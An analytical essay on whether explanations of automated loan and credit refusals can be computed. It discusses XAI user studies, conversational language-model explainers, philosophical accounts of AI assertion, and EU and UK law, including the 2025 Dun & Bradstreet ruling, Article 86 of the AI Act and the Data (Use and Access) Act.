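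The test questions matter more here than the statistics. Participants had to say, among other things, what a credit inquiry is, which kind of inquiry affects the score and how an account becomes delinquent. Only one question concerned the decision about John, and it was about what the system had decided, not why. So the study suggests that the software taught people somewhat more about credit scoring, as the textbook on photosynthesis teaches its subject. It provides little evidence on whether software can explain to one person why a bank refused her.

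In a follow-up, *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali tried to isolate the effect of anticipating questions. They compared three versions of two systems, one for credit approval and one for predicting heart disease, with more than 60 participants. One version presented all the information at once. Another answered only "how" and "why" questions. The most elaborate version answered many more kinds of implicit question and also let people type in their own. Effectiveness rose significantly with what they call "illocutionary power", and this time satisfaction tended to rise with it. But because the most elaborate version both answered more implicit questions and let people ask their own, comparing it with the "how" and "why" version cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

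Sovrano and Vitali present these results as evidence for their account of illocution. However, the number of correct answers measures the text's effect on its readers, which in Austin's terms is perlocutionary. A well-organised website might have the same effect, and nobody would infer from this that it had performed a speech act.

Two years later, in *Perlocution vs Illocution* (2023), Sovrano and Vitali took up the distinction themselves and argued that the right definition of explanation depends on the setting. A teacher who leaves her students baffled has failed, so a perlocutionary standard often suits education best. But that standard requires a judgment about the particular listener, which makes it hard to assess an explanation objectively before anyone has received it. They claim that existing legal systems tend to use an illocutionary standard. EU rules on online platforms, for instance,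 require marketplaces to describe in plain language the main factors behind their product rankings, and a regulator can check such a description without interviewing sellers.

O'Hara also thinks that explanation is illocutionary, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Sovrano and Vitali value the illocutionary standard because an assessor can apply it before the explanation reaches anyone, and a text can pass such a test. O'Hara argued that no text is the explanation. Their "illocutionary" standard seems to be mostly a standard for content and to retain little of Austin's idea of an act. It may still be the more practical standard for a regulator supervising thousands of banks. But if Selbst and Powles are right that information under the GDPR must be meaningful to the person it concerns, the law also contains a perlocutionary element.

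### Systems that hold a conversation

Neither PLEAD's Assistant nor the Bologna software could carry on an open-ended conversation. Tsakalakis and colleagues planned to let customers query the computed explanations, and Sovrano and Vitali added a box for questions, but both systems could draw only on records or documents that somebody had prepared. A language model can respond to whatever an applicant says. If she mentions that she paid off a car loan in March, the model can ask for the exact date, explain how lenders report repayments and try again when she misunderstands. Such a conversation is a process by any ordinary standard, so O'Hara's premise that explanation is "a process, not a text" is a much weaker objection to computing explanations this way.

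*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats this as the start of a new kind of system, "Explanatory AI", as distinct from explainable AI. It draws on research on human explanation for the idea that explanations are causal, contrastive and relative to their audience, and combines this with a healthcare study to derive five requirements for designers. By 1991, William Swartout and his colleagues had pursued the same ambition with a framework that let expert systems explain their strategies and terminology. Language models make it possible to do this for listeners whose questions no designer foresaw.

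People seem to learn from such conversations, but they may also trust them too much. Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had about 300 people judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could consult a dashboard of explanations, and others could question a chat interface, one version of which ran on a language model. Those with the chat interface understood the system better and trusted it more than those with the dashboard. But both groups followed the system's advice when they should not have, and the language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

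The participants played the loan officer, not the applicant. The result is therefore awkward for O'Hara as well as for his opponents, since he wants people to take computed accounts as inputs and do the explaining themselves. An officer who enjoyed talking with the software may pass on its mistakes with too much confidence. Models have improved a great deal since the study, but a more fluent one could as easily increase the over-reliance as reduce it.

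A language model can also produce a plausible sentence about a late payment that never happened, or about a factor that the scoring system never used. PLEAD's older technique avoids this problem because the Explanation Assistant takes any late payment it mentions from a record. Designers could use a language model for the conversation and a system like PLEAD's to supply the facts. That would help make the explanations accurate, but it would not settle who is doing the explaining.

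### Whether a machine can perform the act

Suppose an applicant types questions about her loan refusal into a chat window, and a loan officer and a language model would send her exactly the same replies. She would understand the refusal equally well in either case. If explaining means adapting what one says until the other person understands, then the model explains the refusal just as the officer would. But if explaining requires a speaker who intends to be understood and is accountable for what he says, identical replies are not enough to establish whether the model explained it.

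In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs and intentions. They start from what the systems plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from how they compute. On their view, answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. If this is right, language models can meet Achinstein's conditions, and O'Hara's premise that explaining is an illocutionary act gives no reason to exclude them. The weak point is the starting observation, since a sceptic will say that the model produces text which *we* use as an answer, and that calling this "answering" in the full sense assumes the conclusion.

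Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) reach a different result without relying on a theory of consciousness or of inner intentions. In *AI Assertion*, they propose two requirements for a system to assert something. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. They think models trained for accuracy may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Their argument extends fairly easily to explanation, because a person who explains a refusal normally asserts that certain facts led to it. A loan officer who invents a late payment can lose his job or at least his reputation, but an applicant who catches a language model in the same falsehood can complain about it without being able to sanction the model.

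Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that explainable AI shows a model's reasons for its classifications. If Graff is right, a chatbot that reports "the bank's model refused you because of your debt" may be citing a cause without giving anybody's reason. The reasons for treating debt as a risk, or for setting the threshold at 0.50, would belong to people at the bank, and the chatbot could report them if somebody had told it what they were.

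Perhaps the bank is the speaker. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it held the airline liable for wrong advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Butlin and Viebahn likewise allow that people can make assertions by proxy through an AI system. On this view, the applicant can hold the bank responsible whether or not the model has a mind.

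It is less clear that the bank intends her to understand the refusal in the way Achinstein's definition requires, because nobody at the bank has read the words or knows that she asked. The bank has only a general intention that its chatbot should tell customers the truth. If that intention is enough, the bank was already explaining in 2020 without a language model.

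## What the argument means for regulating automated decisions, 2020 to 2026

A regulator has to decide what a bank must do after refusing someone a loan, even if philosophers disagree about who is doing the explaining. O'Hara's premises have fairly definite consequences for that decision, but these have to be inferred because he asked what explaining is rather than what the law should require.

If explaining is an act, somebody has to perform it, so the regulator would make a person or team at the bank responsible for explaining each refusal. If it is also a process, the applicant must be able to ask follow-up questions, so even a clear letter would not be enough to meet the bank's duty.

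The regulator would also check whether the applicant can contest the decision, a requirement of Article 22(3) of the GDPR. O'Hara's premise about illocutionary acts doesn't support this requirement, since an act of explaining can leave the applicant baffled. The regulator could interview a sample of refused applicants to see whether they can name the fact or rule they would dispute and know who can change the outcome. An applicant who has received only the line "debt: −0.14" would probably fail this test.

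A regulator who took this view could still encourage computed explanations as inputs, but would object to a bank that sent them out and did nothing more.

### The UK guidance of 2020

In May 2020, two months before O'Hara's workshop talk, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published joint guidance on explaining AI decisions. A later edition, *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), describes the guidance as good practice and "not a statutory code", so a bank does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

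In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the guidance divides explanations into six types:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in non-technical language;
- responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review;
- data: what data went into the decision, and how;
- fairness: what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably;
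- safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate and reliable;
- impact: how it considers and monitors the effects on the person and on society.

The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five factors that affect which type of explanation to put first: the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency of the decision and the audience. The audience factor is the closest to O'Hara's position. People who know the field may want the rationale, while others may care more about whom they can ask. When the data and inferences are very complex, the ICO accepts that some people would rather have an expert, such as their doctor, assess the rationale for them.

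The responsibility type of explanation goes some way towards making somebody answerable. Organisations should tell people how to reach the team that reviews decisions, how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider, though they need not name an individual. If a bank buys its software from another firm, the bank keeps the primary responsibility, according to the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*. Under the guidance, organisations should also explain how a statistical result applies to the particular person's circumstances, which a list of factors does not do. An officer who had checked the printout against the applicant's file could give that explanation.

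The guidance offers less on follow-up questions. The contact it requires is for a review of the decision, which is not quite the same as a chance to ask what "default" means. Most of the advice concerns which information to assemble beforehand, so an organisation could follow much of it by designing a good set of documents. The ICO names challenging a decision as a purpose of several of the six explanation types, but it treats this as an aim and not as a test that an explanation must pass.

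### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved.

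She then tried to enforce that decision. The City of Vienna refused because it thought the firm had already told her enough, so she went to court again. The Viennese court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the firm's actual profiling had apparently rated her not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the expert wanted the firm to add a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

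On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to give their view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot properly do without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued in 2017, and it largely rules out the reading that Article 15 requires only general information about a system.

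The Court did not require everything the expert had listed. It considered neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) describes Articles 13 to 15 as granting rights to information without a substantive right to a *detailed* explanation. After the ruling, it is still defensible to say that the articles grant no right to a detailed explanation, but no longer that they grant no right to an explanation at all.

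Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a firm must then show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer sees. It also held that Austrian law could not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

By O'Hara's standards, the ruling is strongest on contesting decisions and weaker on who must explain them. The duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet because the Court had held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another company draws heavily on it. The scoring firm knows how it calculated the score but cannot offer her a phone contract. A regulator who followed O'Hara would probably want the operator to explain its decision as well.

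The ruling also doesn't require a conversation. A firm could comply by generating a clear counterfactual statement for every customer, without anyone reading it first. This doesn't contradict O'Hara, whose claim was not about the law, but it does mean that a statement he would call an input can legally count as an explanation. The facts of the case support him more than the holding does. The customer already had a text that did not fit the refusal. More than five years after the first judgment in her favour, the Court held that the firm must explain any such discrepancy, which amounts to answering a follow-up question.

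### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions can miss. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" AI system, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice after seeing the system's score. The person affected has the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and not on the provider that developed it. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

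Article 86 serves the refused applicant better than the arrangement in the Austrian case, because she can put her request to the bank that refused her. Its wording also suits O'Hara's view that explaining the software's output is not enough. To describe the system's role in the procedure, the bank has to say what its staff did with the score, which a list of weighted factors does not show. But the article does not mention follow-up questions, and it does not itself give her a right to contest the decision or have a person review it.

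It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act. Under the amended Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III do not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. National Law Review includes credit assessment among these uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not listed among the postponed parts, so on its face it already applies.

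A bank could plausibly reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list exists. Her reading of the dates is sound, but she may struggle to get an informative explanation until December 2027, because the provider's duty to supply the instructions a bank would use to write one is also postponed.

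The Omnibus that took effect in July 2026 amended the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR. The wider Digital Omnibus package, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend Article 22. One change would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes.

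### The UK after Article 22

The UK took a different course in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025. The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, and the ICO now states that all of its data protection provisions are in force. The new articles allow software alone to make significant decisions in more cases than Article 22 did, and keep tight restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as health data. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) contrasts this "more permissive framework" with the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, and notes that UK consumers are generally not entitled to reasons when a lender rejects them. UK courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

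The new safeguards fit the implications of O'Hara's view better than that contrast suggests. Under Article 22C, an organisation must give people "information about decisions" that software alone has taken about them, and enable them to "make representations", obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A person who can make representations to a human can at least begin a conversation. The duty to provide information is the weak part, because "information" is vaguer than "explanation", and a bank might argue that a refusal notice with a line about credit history satisfies it.

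Article 22C's safeguards also have a gap, because they apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The EU's Article 22 has the same gap. If a loan officer considers the file carefully and refuses the loan without ever speaking to the applicant, the applicant gets none of these safeguards. Lawmakers focused on whether a person takes part in the decision, whereas O'Hara's argument is about whether a person explains it, and a bank can easily do the first without the second. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it applies even when software did not decide alone.

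### What legal experts thought of four methods

All these rules leave organisations to choose what to send. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in the GDPR and AI to judge some possible explanations. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of roughly half an hour each. In the scenario, a bank's model gives each customer a risk score and refuses credit unless the score is below 0.5. The experts read the explanations as if they were the bank's internal legal consultant, though the explanations were meant for ordinary customers.

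State and colleagues trained the model on German credit data and produced explanations with four methods. Global SHAP shows how much each factor matters across all customers, and local SHAP shows how much each one raised or lowered a single customer's score. DiCE gives counterfactual examples, which are similar customers the model would have accepted. LORE gives the rule behind the refusal and a second rule that would have led to a different outcome. Every expert saw global SHAP and two of the other three, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for a customer it had misjudged.

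The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Global SHAP did worst because it contained nothing about the individual. DiCE did somewhat better, and a small majority thought a customer could use it to contest the refusal, but they did not think it would let her check whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said it "seems great to make a customer happy" but did not help with assessing the risk of discrimination. This is a reason for caution about the Court's suggestion in the Austrian case, because a counterfactual can tell a customer how to get accepted in future without giving her any reason to think the bank was wrong to refuse her.

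The experts split evenly over whether a customer could use local SHAP to contest a refusal. One said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they know where to inquire further. If so, a regulator should test directly whether customers can contest a decision, and not assume that they can because they understand the explanation. The experts' judgments were much the same whether or not the model had been right about the customer.

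The researchers acknowledge that nine participants are too few for percentages, and only four of them assessed LORE. No refused customer took part, but if lawyers who specialise in this area struggled with the charts, most bank customers probably would too. For the outputs it tested, the study supports O'Hara's claim that such outputs do not explain a decision on their own. Many of the complaints were about format, and the experts mainly suggested adding plain text alongside the charts, layering the presentation and allowing some interaction. Software can do all of this, and PLEAD's sentences and later chat systems did part of it. In two interviews, experts also wanted the bank to justify its decision as well as describe it, which is harder to automate.

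### The cost of talking to people

A practical objection is that individual dialogue costs too much. A lender that refused a million applicants a year and spent fifteen minutes explaining each refusal would need 250,000 staff hours, or about 156 full-time employees working 1,600 hours a year. The cost is proportionally higher for small contracts. At €30 an hour, a fifteen-minute call costs €7.50, most of the first month's payment on the Austrian customer's phone contract. A company that had to bear this cost might stop serving marginal customers or raise its prices.

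The best reply is that the lender can send each applicant a computed account and have staff talk only to those who ask. If 2% ask, the same calculation gives 5,000 hours, or about three people. The lender needs some staff like these anyway, because both the GDPR and the UK's new articles entitle people to human intervention in decisions made by software alone. The arrangement is also consistent with O'Hara's title, which rules out only explanations that are wholly computable. If staff keep hearing the same misunderstanding, they can have the standard text rewritten, which also helps applicants who never call.

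The reply depends on the right people asking, and they may not. Someone who speaks poor English, or who has been refused many times and expects to be refused again, may give up. So a low number of calls could mean either that the computed account is excellent or that it is useless. The regulator's interviews with a sample of refused applicants would help to tell which, and would cost far less than a million calls.

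### Justification and oversight

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) raise the more basic objection that justification matters more than explanation. An explanation describes how the bank came to refuse the applicant, while a justification gives good grounds for refusing her. In the invented loan model from the 2020 discussion, she loses 0.05 for having moved recently. She may understand this and still want to know why a bank should penalise people for moving. If recent movers repay as reliably as everyone else, no explanation makes the penalty acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* makes a related distinction between procedural fairness, which includes the right to explanation, and substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination.

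This affects O'Hara's view of what organisations *should* do, but not his claim about what software *can* do. A regulator with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on testing whether lenders' models are accurate and fair before paying anyone to discuss individual refusals. The ICO partly anticipates the point in its UK guidance, where it describes the primary aim of explaining as "justifying a particular result to the individual".

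But a well-justified rule can still produce a bad decision when the facts are wrong. An audit of a million loans may confirm that penalising heavy debt is reasonable without revealing that the bank counted a car loan one applicant had already paid off. She is the most likely to notice the error, but she can't unless somebody tells her what the bank counted. So the objection is strong when her complaint is about the bank's rule and much weaker when it is about her own record.

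Stefan Buijsman's 2026 defence of explanations fits the second kind of complaint. He argues that they improve outcomes through oversight. For example, a reviewer who sees that debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.14 has something specific to check, which overall accuracy figures would not provide. Whether reviewers catch more mistakes this way is an empirical question, and the over-reliance that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju found in their loan experiment is discouraging.

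If explanations are valuable only for oversight, the bank could give them to its own reviewers and send the applicant nothing. O'Hara's concern for the person affected would then need another justification, most obviously her right to contest the decision. Buijsman's reasoning can be extended to the applicant, though, because she knows whether the record is true, while a reviewer inside the bank sees only what it contains.
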